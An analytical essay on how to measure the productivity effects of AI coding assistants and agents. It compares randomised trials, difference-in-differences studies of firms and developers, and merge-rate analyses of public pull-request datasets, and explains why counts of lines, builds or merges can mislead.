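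The same data also show how a comparison without random assignment can mislead. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. This method, applied to developers who took up Copilot and those who hadn't, gives a rise in pull requests of 8% at Microsoft, far below the randomised estimate, and 53% at Accenture, far above it. The randomised estimates are so imprecise that chance could account for some of both gaps. But a company relying on the simpler comparison wouldn't know whether its estimate was likely to be too high or too low.

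#### What the builds add

A build turns source code into a program that can run. At Accenture, builds nearly doubled, while the share that succeeded fell about nine percentage points from 51%. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and then compiling the project to look for errors. Counting only builds would have made this trial and error look like a large gain in productivity.

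Even a successful build is weak evidence that code works, because a function that adds a discount instead of subtracting it can still build. Reviewer approval is better evidence, and reviewers at Microsoft approved pull requests more often after developers took up Copilot, by about six percentage points from a base of 60%. Comments, merge conflicts and time to merge showed no statistically significant change. None of these outcomes shows whether a test ran the new code and checked the result.

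Cui and colleagues treat a pull request as a unit of work whose scope stays fairly stable within an organisation. That assumption was reasonable for code completion, since developers still wrote each change step by step and decided how to divide it. It's harder to make for agents, given that DX found that the median pull request grew by 64% in a year.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

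Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided that assumption in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by randomising tasks and timing them. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests, divided where possible into tasks of up to two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. In nearly all cases, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on the task.

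The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They submitted each change for the project's normal review and reported how long it took, including any revisions the reviewer asked for. Because they had defined the tasks before random assignment, nobody could look more productive by splitting one task into two.

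Becker and colleagues estimate the effect with this equation:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Including the forecast adjusts for differences in task difficulty. For equally hard tasks, e^β is then the typical time with AI divided by the typical time without it.

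That ratio was 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, partly because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. People's impressions of their own speed-up seem to be unreliable, even after weeks of using the tool.

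Several checks support the slowdown. It is 25% when measured by the length of the screen recordings and 24% when measured by self-reported times for the same tasks. Reviewers hadn't looked at 27 of the changes by the end of the study. If each of those had needed another hour of work in one group and none in the other, the slowdown would be 14% or 23%, depending on which group needed the extra hour. Developers broke the rule against AI in only three of 54 recorded tasks.

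The setting probably explains much of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often spent time reading and testing the ones they rejected. AI slowed them most on the kinds of task they knew well. Someone working on a small new project, or in unfamiliar code, might well have gained from the same tools.

### How slower tasks can produce more code

The tasks that took longer also seem to have produced more code, though how much more is very uncertain. Kwa compared pull requests from the ten developers who had completed some with AI allowed and some with it disallowed, and found 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines added when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval). Becker and colleagues measured lines per hour of forecast work and found 47% more with AI allowed. Their result has a p-value of 0.16, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up by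 chance about one time in six if AI had no effect.

Developers can produce more code and still work more slowly, because typing is only part of a task. The screen recordings show that developers with AI spend a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. If an AI writes 147 lines where the developer would have written 100, the lines appear quickly, but the developer has 47% more code to read and correct.

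Take a task that needs 100 minutes and 100 lines without AI. With AI it needs 119 minutes and 147 lines, using the two estimates from the trial:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 100 | 119 | +19% |
| Lines per hour | 60 | 74 | +24% |
| Pull requests per hour, one per task | 0.60 | 0.50 | −16% |
| Pull requests per hour, two per task with AI | 0.60 | 1.01 | +68% |

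A company counting lines would have concluded that AI made these developers 24% more productive. With Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 times as many lines, the figure would have been 54%. Counting merged pull requests is more accurate as long as each task remains one pull request, because the count then falls in line with the longer task times. The count becomes badly misleading if developers split longer changes in two, which they might reasonably do because small changes are easier to review.

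The extra lines may be useful, since some developers said AI led them to make tedious improvements they would otherwise have skipped. If a longer change includes useful tests or handles more cases, measuring only time misses that benefit. But the extra work probably doesn't explain the slowdown, because the slowdown was smaller among developers who reported doing more than the task required.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

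METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who brought more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. By then many were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

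METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speed-up from AI was probably larger. A growing share of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

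Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds four of the tasks that AI speeds up, the tasks left in the trial take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI, a saving of only 8%. Assignment is still random, but the result covers only the tasks that developers submit.

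TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That fits METR's explanation, because developers had most reason to keep such tasks out of the trial. The reanalysis doesn't show how large the speed-up was on the tasks they withheld.

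Agents also made time hard to measure. Developers often switched to something unrelated while an agent worked, so it was unclear how much time each task took. Some developers abandoned tasks once they learned they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, differed depending on whether AI was allowed, even though the tasks were set in advance.

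Each of METR's ideas for a better design has a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI, but they would cover less of developers' ordinary work. Randomising developers instead of tasks would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, though it would deter even more people from joining and make the estimate less precise. Setting everyone the same tasks would prevent selective submission, but METR would no longer be studying work that developers chose for themselves.

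Developers' reluctance is evidence that they value AI, but it can't replace a measurement, because participants in the first trial believed AI was helping them while it slowed them down. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff, who knew that participants in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

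### Trials with set tasks

In the trial reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to build a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Becker and colleagues note that the server had to pass automated tests, which the programmers could see, and that those with Copilot were 56% faster. Because timing stopped when the server passed the tests, completion time is a better measure of working code than a merge count, though only for a small exercise that probably resembled a lot of Copilot's training data.

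Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, used a similar design to study a coding agent. They gave 54 computer-science students 50 minutes to build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so the trial doesn't compare AI with no AI. Both ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was already old by then.

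There were no merges to count. A newer AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the finished code against 15 rules that the students hadn't seen, such as centring the page. A manual check of 20 submissions agreed almost perfectly with its grades. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the rules, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. All the students then added features using only the chatbot, and those who had used the agent did little better than the others, despite starting from more accurate code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that head start, the former agent users did worse than the others.

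Shen and Tamkin's 2026 trial supports the same conclusion, although it studied AI assistance during a learning task, not ordinary work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises the trial of 52 developers as finding no statistically significant gain in speed with AI, and scores 17% lower on a later test without it. The trial measured time and understanding, and it too did not count merges. A merge count would miss the loss of understanding until somebody had to repair or extend the code, and even then the repair would count as another merge.

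Such harms may not always appear. *Echoes of AI* (2025) studied developers who extended, by hand, code that others had written with an AI assistant, and found that the earlier AI use neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt them. Those assistants were older than the agents people use now, and developers who extend other people's code never had the understanding that the students lost.

A trial can use hidden tests instead of a judge to decide when a timed task is finished. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten professional developers used Copilot to add a tournament feature to a golf application. They could run the required tests at any time but couldn't read them, so neither they nor the agent could simply write code to fit the tests' wording. They couldn't start the next task until the current one passed. All ten used AI, so the study gives no estimate of its effect, but a randomised trial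 could use the same rule.

*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, a larger trial with set tasks, ran from 6 July to 8 August 2026 at a big IT services firm based in India, according to its registration. Employees worked through two blocks of seven programming tasks, each lasting three and a half hours. Because the list of tasks was fixed, nobody could raise their total by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

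### Where counts and times agree

Trials that count pull requests and trials that time tasks have both found gains from AI. With Copilot, programmers built the web server faster, and developers at the three companies Cui and colleagues studied completed more pull requests. METR's second trial also points towards a speed-up. The clear exception is METR's first trial, whose developers knew their large, old projects unusually well. Cui and colleagues found that less experienced developers gained more from Copilot, so differences in experience may explain the trials' differing results as much as differences in outcome measure do.

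A weekly count and a time per task also answer different questions:

pull requests per week = hours spent on them per week ÷ hours per pull request

If Copilot makes coding more pleasant and a developer spends 25% more hours on it, the weekly count of pull requests rises by 25% even if every change takes as long as before. There are hints that this could happen in METR's first trial, where some developers said that AI made the work feel easier and 69% went on using Cursor afterwards. A company may be glad of the extra pull requests, but it loses whatever else the developer would have done with those hours.

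Studies are hard to compare partly because researchers measure so many different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and found 187 markers of productivity and related outcomes. A study typically uses about five. A trial could settle much of the disagreement by recording merges and hours for the same developers, together with the share of new lines covered by tests and the results of tests that the developers didn't write. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests without this test data, and METR timed the work but left testing to each project's usual process. So a trial can establish that AI caused 26% more pull requests without showing how many of the extra ones worked.

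## Before-and-after studies of firms and developers

Many developers no longer want to do half their work without AI, as METR found, and this makes new randomised trials of agents hard to run. Most evidence on agents in ordinary work therefore comes from companies and developers who adopted them in their own time. Researchers usually analyse it with difference-in-differences. Suppose two groups of firms merge these numbers of pull requests per developer per week:

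| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted agents | 2.0 | 2.8 | +0.8 |
| Firms that didn't | 1.6 | 2.0 | +0.4 |

After adoption, the adopters' figure was 40% higher than both their own earlier figure and the other firms' figure for the same period. But the other firms gained 0.4 without agents. If the adopters would also have gained 0.4 without agents, they would have reached 2.4, so agents added only the remaining 0.4, a rise of 17%.

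The method mainly assumes that both groups would have changed alike without agents, which is called parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers check whether the groups moved together before adoption. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but that doesn't rule out that a firm bought agents because it was about to start a big project. The result also depends on whether "alike" means by the same amount or by the same percentage. The other firms grew by 25%. If the adopters would have grown by 25% too, they would have reached 2.5 without agents, and the rise attributed to agents would be 12%.

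Firms rarely adopt coding agents on the same date. A firm that adopts in June can serve as a comparison for one that adopted in January, but only until June. After that, agents are also raising the June firm's count of merged pull requests, so the January firm's gain would look too small. Older statistical methods often included these invalid comparisons. Newer ones compare adopters only with firms that haven't adopted yet or never do.

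### From pull requests to finished work

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times between January 2021 and March 2026. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events, including code changes, calendar entries and updates in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking work. They argue that a firm's adoption date depended largely on how long its security checks, legal approval and pilot took, which need not be related to how fast the firm was growing. That's reasonable, although firms that approve software quickly may also do other things quickly.

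| Outcome | Code-suggestion and chat assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Resolved Jira issues | small rise, not significant | small rise, not significant |

These figures are averages over whole firms, including engineers who didn't use the tools, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The figures count pull requests submitted for review, and merged pull requests may have risen by less than 23%.

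A Jira issue counts as resolved once its code is live, so resolved issues measure useful output better than merges do. Jira also groups issues into epics, which are whole projects or features. Agents didn't significantly raise the number of completed epics either, and Chen and Stratton's estimates for agents rule out an output gain of more than 12%. If pull requests did rise by 23%, the average pull request contributed at least 9% less to finished work than before (1.12 ÷ 1.23 = 0.91), and a count of pull requests wouldn't show that drop.

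Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Suppose a team submits 20 pull requests a week and can review 20. Agents raise submissions to 25, so five a week pile up. If each review also takes longer and the team gets through only 18, it finishes less work than before despite writing more code. A count of merges would show this drop because unreviewed changes stay unmerged, but not if the firm responded to the queue by letting developers merge without review.

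The number of resolved issues could also stay flat because each issue has become larger. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time didn't change. But the prediction can reflect only what the record contains, so it wouldn't show an improvement if engineers now resolve similarly described issues more thoroughly, for example with better tests.

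Other explanations are harder to check. An engineer with an agent may fix a small fault without opening an issue, so Jira never records that work. Product managers may also write too few issues to keep up with faster engineers. The longer reviews are direct evidence of a bottleneck, but they don't show that the bottleneck explains the whole gap.

A firm could also use agents to do the same work with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, but their estimate for engineers is imprecise and rules out only a decline of more than 13.8%. A firm that maintained its output with 13.8% fewer engineers would be producing 16% more per engineer.

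### Smaller gains at each later stage

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap among more than 100,000 individual developers on GitHub. They followed each developer's output from lines of code to releases, the packaged versions of a program that users install. They matched every adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because someone who seems not to use AI today may be using it privately. But anything else that changed between the two years, such as better chatbots, can look like an effect of the tool.

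The table shows the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The figures for autonomous agents count only the agents' own output, as a percentage of the developer's output before adoption.

| Weekly outcome | Autocomplete | Formula's prediction for autocomplete | Agents supervised by the developer | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | starting value | +741% | +658% |
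| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +19% | +65% | +72% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | not estimated |

The predictions come from a simple model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work, such as checking and coordination, that hasn't become any faster. If one stage grows by a factor G, the next grows by

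G_next = (0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines. From this, the formula gives 1.54 times as many files, then 1.30 times as many commits, and so on down to 1.09 times as many releases. Most of the drop occurs between lines and files. Even if lines of code grew without limit, the number of files would grow by a factor of at most 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59, because the human work would limit it.

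The exponents follow from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning extra code is a poor substitute for human work at the next stage. Demirer and colleagues chose this value and the weight of 0.75 to fit the autocomplete results, so the close match is not an independent test of the model. They also call the model highly stylised. Kwa thought values much below 0.5 were implausible for Anthropic's researchers, but he was considering the trade-off between coding and other research work.

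At the middle stages, supervised agents did better than the formula predicts, probably because they also help developers put together commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by about twice as much as commits. These agents typically deliver a finished task as a pull request, so they look most productive when output is measured in pull requests.

Each figure in the table is an average of individual percentages, which gives a lot of weight to people who did little before. If one developer goes from one commit a week to three and another goes from 20 to 22, their average gain is 105%, but their combined output rises only 19%, from 21 commits to 25. Supervised agents raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter of developers, compared with 217% among the least active.

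Gains at different stages are harder to compare because the sample changes. Demirer and colleagues had to exclude people with no releases before adoption from the release analysis, because a percentage change from zero has no meaning. The commit analysis included 17,346 people who adopted Claude Code, and 2,800 of them remained in the release analysis. Those who remained were probably more active than the rest, and would have gained less at any stage. Gains still shrink from stage to stage in a separate analysis by activity level, so the change in sample is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Releases are also a crude unit, since a team that releases monthly may keep doing so even if each release contains twice as much.

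Developers may also take up a new tool just when they are getting busier. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. They found no lasting change in commits with GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and a 23% increase with Docker, a tool for packaging software. Docker may have caused some of that increase, so 23% is best read as an upper limit on the error from this timing. Subtracting all of it would still leave most of the 109% increase for supervised agents.

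Demirer and colleagues also studied how new apps fared after publication. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings went from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may have no time to discover them, in which case the code could be excellent and the merges still worth little to anyone.

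### Speed and quality after adoption

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared 806 open-source repositories that adopted the code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that didn't. They dated adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor instruction file. Using only months without Cursor, they estimated each project's usual output and the changes over time that projects shared, then used these to predict what each adopter would have produced without Cursor. The estimated effect is the difference between actual and predicted output.

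Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, and developers added three to five times as many lines in the first month. Both gains were gone after two months. Two measures of quality got worse and stayed worse. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that looks for possible faults without running the code, rose by 30%, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%.

Larger projects have more warnings because they have more code. Once He and colleagues adjusted for size, the effect on warnings disappeared, but complexity was about 9% higher than in comparable projects without Cursor. So most of the apparent decline in quality comes from having more code, which takes more work to maintain, rather than from each line being worse.

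He and colleagues suggest that complexity then slows developers down. This probably explains only part of why the gain faded, because they calculate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's benefit. They consider it highly plausible that many people tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor instruction files. But people tend to edit these files when they are working hard on a project, so those months might have been productive anyway.

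Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when its agent was new and models were much weaker. The projects were also small, with a median of three contributors and 18 pull requests in their entire history. The study by He and colleagues measured commits and lines of code, so it doesn't show what happened to merges.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago counted merged pull requests at organisations that were already using Cursor when its agent became the default. The count rose by 39% relative to organisations that weren't using Cursor, according to Schulz's summary on Cursor's own site, *The productivity impact of coding agents*. The average merged pull request didn't change significantly in lines or files, so developers don't seem to have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that developers reverted didn't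 change significantly. The share of bug fixes fell slightly, which could mean that there were fewer bugs or that developers gave them less attention.

Sarkar's wider study covers tens of thousands of users, but the merge figure compares only 24 organisations using Cursor with eight others, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). A slow quarter at two or three of those eight could noticeably inflate the estimate. Chen and Stratton's 23% comes from far more firms and is probably a better guide to the average company, even though it is based on submitted rather than merged pull requests.

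A rise in merges is less worrying if developers also test more. Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. All three measures of testing discipline improved slightly relative to the comparison group. The only large effect was on pull request descriptions, which became 77% longer. Agents easily write long descriptions, so the extra length may not mean that anyone is explaining changes more carefully. The improvement in testing is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the new code the tests run.

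Awan also found that reviews had become faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they changed about as much in repositories where agents weren't visibly contributing. A plain before-and-after comparison would have made the change look like an effect of agents. Reviewers in the repositories without visible agents may still have been using AI privately, so the result doesn't rule out AI as a cause of lighter reviews.

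### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

In the studies so far, companies or developers chose when to start using a tool. Hua instead used a government-imposed suspension to test whether the same people get more pull requests merged when they have a more capable model. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later a US export-control directive forced the company to suspend access for every customer for 19 days, until 1 July.

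Hua followed 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request with Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems, and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. Fable 5 accounted for 82% of the 297 developers' pull requests in the sample before its suspension, less than 1% during the suspension, and 27% in the two weeks after access returned.

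The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when developers had access to Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Developers didn't always use Fable 5 when they had access, so Hua divides this estimate by the difference in use with and without access, as Cui and colleagues did for Copilot. This gives an estimated effect of 2.7 points for pull requests that used the model (interval −2.6 to +8.0).

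Hua got a more precise estimate from five ordinary model upgrades by comparing the pull requests of 1,208 developers in the weeks before and after they switched to a new Claude model. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the developers chose whether to switch. But people who switch at once are probably good at using new tools, which should have made the upgrades look better.

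One reading is that better models add little to developers' everyday work. Another is that the merge rate couldn't have risen much, however good the models were.

#### A measure with little room to rise

Before the upgrades, developers merged 94.5% of their pull requests within a week, and 84% of developers merged all of theirs. Even a perfect model could have raised the rate by at most 5.5 points. A model that halved the unmerged share would have raised it by 2.75 points, which is well inside the interval from the suspension, but the upgrade results rule out a gain of that size. The new models might have written far better code without producing such a gain, because developers also leave pull requests unmerged when plans change or they find another solution.

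The merges also involved little outside judgement, since 95% of those in Hua's closer sample were self-merges and 90% had no outside approval. Even people with no visible connection to a repository merged 94% of their accepted changes themselves, probably because GitHub doesn't publicly show everyone's permissions. If a developer takes a quick look and merges whatever the agent produces, a better model can prevent a serious bug without affecting the merge rate, because the developer would have merged the buggy version too.

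Hua tried several outcomes with more room to change. Before the upgrades, developers merged about 77% of pull requests within an hour, and the estimated change in this share was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +1.8. Among people who had left at least one pull request unmerged the week before, those who switched did 1.3 points worse than those who didn't, with an interval from −6.9 to +4.3. These results make it harder to explain the findings by the ceiling alone. But both outcomes still depend on a developer's decision to accept the agent's work, and a careless developer would accept good and bad code alike.

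Automated checks don't depend on that decision. The share of checked pull requests with a failure was 19% overall, so it could have fallen substantially, but it changed by only +0.3 points after the upgrades (−1.4 to +2.0). This is better evidence that the new models made little difference to the quality of routine work, at least as measured by the faults that existing checks can find. Reverts are less informative because they are rare. Developers reverted only 17 of the Fable 5 group's 5,878 merged pull requests within 30 days, and the rate was 0.3% for both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

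#### Merges per week

Unlike the merge rate, a weekly count of merges has no ceiling. If a better model lets a developer finish six changes instead of five, the count rises by 20% even if the merge rate was already 100%. Hua found that developers who switched models merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. The estimate covers six upgrades, including one from February that the merge-rate analysis left out.

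An average upgrade didn't produce a large jump in merges in its first week, but small gains can accumulate. Someone who followed Anthropic's Opus models from version 4.5 to 5.5 went through five upgrades between February and September 2026. Five gains of 2.4% compound to 13%, and five of 10.2%, the top of the interval, compound to 63%. Five changes at the bottom of the interval would compound to a 22% drop. The result is therefore compatible with either steady progress or no progress.

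A week may also be too short for developers to find out what a new model can do. Hua favors the explanation that developers mostly hand over tasks the older model could already complete. The descriptions of their pull requests support this, since their length, the number of files they mentioned and the share of new features did not clearly change after the upgrades. If Hua is right, a better model would matter only when developers gave it harder work.

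Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* gives some evidence that better models lead to more use of AI, from a study of 500 companies using Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026. Demirer and colleagues cite the same research as finding that weekly messages to Cursor's agent rose 44% after two major model releases in late 2025, with the increase concentrated in more complex tasks.

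Demirer and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their data. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the tool's effect on commits was stable for months, then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Users of the original Copilot, whose underlying model didn't change during the study, showed no such rise. Better models are therefore a more likely explanation than growing experience, though the two tools differ in so many ways that experience could still have played a part. Commits can also rise faster than merges because nobody has to accept them.

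Hua's merge rates are weak evidence about how good the models are, because these developers accepted nearly everything. The failed checks and weekly counts are more informative. They suggest that a new model doesn't immediately change routine work very much, but they can't show whether it saves time within each task or what happens once developers become more ambitious.

Merge rates can vary more in other settings. Cursor reports that developers merged between 59% and 67% of the pull requests its cloud agents opened in June 2026, depending on conversation length. When a developer sent only one message, about a third of conversations led to a pull request, and developers merged 67% of those. With 12 or more messages, over four fifths led to a pull request, and developers merged 59%. The long conversations therefore produced at least 47 merges per 100 conversations, compared with about 22 for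 the short ones, despite their lower merge rate. They also took more of the developer's time.

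## Merge rates in public repositories and what decides them

The developers in Hua's study merged almost everything, mostly because they were deciding whether to accept their own work. Merge rates vary much more in popular public projects, where the person who starts an agent often isn't the one who accepts its changes.

Most research on these projects uses AIDev, a public dataset of agent pull requests on GitHub. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a version with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. Five agents wrote them: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Cognition's cloud agent, Devin. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the dataset's merge rates are mainly useful for working out what a merge rate depends on.

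### How AIDev finds agent work

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) lists the searches used to build the first version of the dataset. Devin's pull requests come from its own bot account. The searches find Codex, Copilot and Cursor by their branch prefixes and Claude Code by its co-author line, so they miss pull requests without these signs. They also miss much of what agents do on developers' own machines, where people mostly ran Cursor and Claude Code. The first version had 411,621 pull requests from Codex and only 1,509 from Claude Code, which can't accurately reflect how much people used each.

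Some of the human pull requests used for comparison contain unlabelled AI work. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, found signs of AI or other automation in 3,447 of 28,127 apparently human pull requests, or 12%. They removed these, but pull requests where AI use left no trace remain in the human group. They also treat a co-author line alone as a sign of AI assistance rather than agent work, so a pull request that counts as agent work in the first version of AIDev may not count as agent work in their study.

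Most studies use only a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. AIDev includes the reviews, comments and code changes for this subset. The subset contains under 4% of AIDev's pull requests and has a different mix of agents from the full dataset. In the first version, Codex wrote 90% of all agent pull requests but only 38% of those in repositories with over 500 stars. Popular projects are also more likely to have several maintainers and a procedure for accepting outside work. A merge rate from the subset is therefore a poor guide to the small projects that received the other 96%.

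### Merge rates by agent and task

In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) calculated the merge rate across all submitted pull requests in the subset. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) kept only 7,156 pull requests that were closed, had a permissive licence and had received a review or comment from someone other than their creator. The first four rates in the table come from Rahman and colleagues' data, and the last column comes from Pinna and colleagues. The rate for all tasks is weighted by the number of pull requests of each type.

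| Agent | All tasks | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes | All tasks, closed after outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 92% | 81% | 82% | 78% |
| Cursor | 65% | 74% | 60% | 68% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 75% | 57% | 57% | 72% |
| Devin | 54% | 71% | 54% | 43% | 62% |
| Copilot | 43% | 61% | 38% | 42% | 68% |

Codex's lead over Copilot is 40 percentage points in the first column and 10 in the last. The gap narrows because excluding pull requests that were still open raises Copilot's merge rate, while excluding those that nobody else had commented on removes many of Codex's. Among pull requests that add tests, Codex leads Devin by 84% to 50% across all submissions but trails it by 60% to 65% across those with outside feedback. Much of Codex's advantage seems to come from changes that only the developer who requested them looked at.

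Merge rates also depend on task type. In Pinna and colleagues' sample, developers merged 82.1% of documentation changes and 66.1% of new features. Among the common task types, routine chores had the highest rate, at 84.0%, and performance improvements had the lowest, at 55.4%. Agents may be better at writing documentation than code, but reviewers may also be less strict about documentation because bad writing can't crash a program.

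These differences can make an overall merge rate misleading. Suppose two agents each open 100 pull requests:

| | Documentation | New features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 64 of 80 merged (80%) | 12 of 20 merged (60%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |
| Agent B | 17 of 20 merged (85%) | 52 of 80 merged (65%) | 69 of 100 (69%) |

In an example of Simpson's paradox, agent B does better on both kinds of task, but agent A leads overall by seven points because most of agent A's work is documentation.

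In AIDev, however, task mix explains hardly any of the gap between Codex and Copilot. If Copilot had Codex's mix of tasks but kept its own merge rate for each task type, its overall rate would still be 43%. Task mix could matter more for changes over time. Between the earlier and later parts of Pinna and colleagues' data, new features rose by 18 percentage points as a share of Claude Code's pull requests, and documentation fell by 23. A shift that large could lower an agent's merge rate even while its work was improving.

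### Failures in public and in private

A merge rate also depends on how many of an agent's failed attempts become pull requests. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and succeeds at six. If it opens a pull request for every attempt, developers merge six of ten, or 60%. If it works privately and its user discards three of the four failures before opening any pull requests, developers merge six of seven, or 86%. The agent is equally good in both cases, and the project gets the same six changes.

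Copilot's cloud agent opens a public pull request before doing the work, which took a median of 12.8 minutes in Li and colleagues' data. Every abandoned attempt is therefore on record, while an agent on a laptop can fail repeatedly before anyone else sees a pull request. Nobody seems to have measured how many attempts developers discard in private, so the merge rates can't be corrected for this.

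Agents also differ in what happens to pull requests that people ignore. In the first version of AIDev, developers had merged 38% of Copilot's pull requests in projects with over 500 stars, 32% were closed without a merge, and 30% were still open. Devin had 49% merged, 48% closed without a merge and only 3% open, probably in part because it closes its own pull requests after a week of inactivity. Devin's merge rate is well ahead of Copilot's when all submitted pull requests are counted, but Copilot leads by 54% to 50% when open ones are excluded.

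### The submitter's standing

Long before coding agents existed, whether a change was merged depended partly on who submitted it. In a 2014 analysis by Tsay and colleagues, cited in *Merged, Not Measured*, social ties counted for more than tests. That isn't necessarily favouritism, since a maintainer who has seen ten good changes from someone has reason to expect the eleventh to be good too.

In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analyzed 40,214 pull requests from AIDev, 6,618 of them written by people. They described each pull request by 64 features, then measured how much worse a statistical model explained merges when they removed each group of features. The submitter's attributes, such as followers and earlier reviews, accounted for 69% of the model's explanatory power for human pull requests and 76% for agent ones. Reviews and discussion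 together accounted for 7% for human pull requests and 5% for agent ones, while the size of the change and its commits accounted for about 4% for both.

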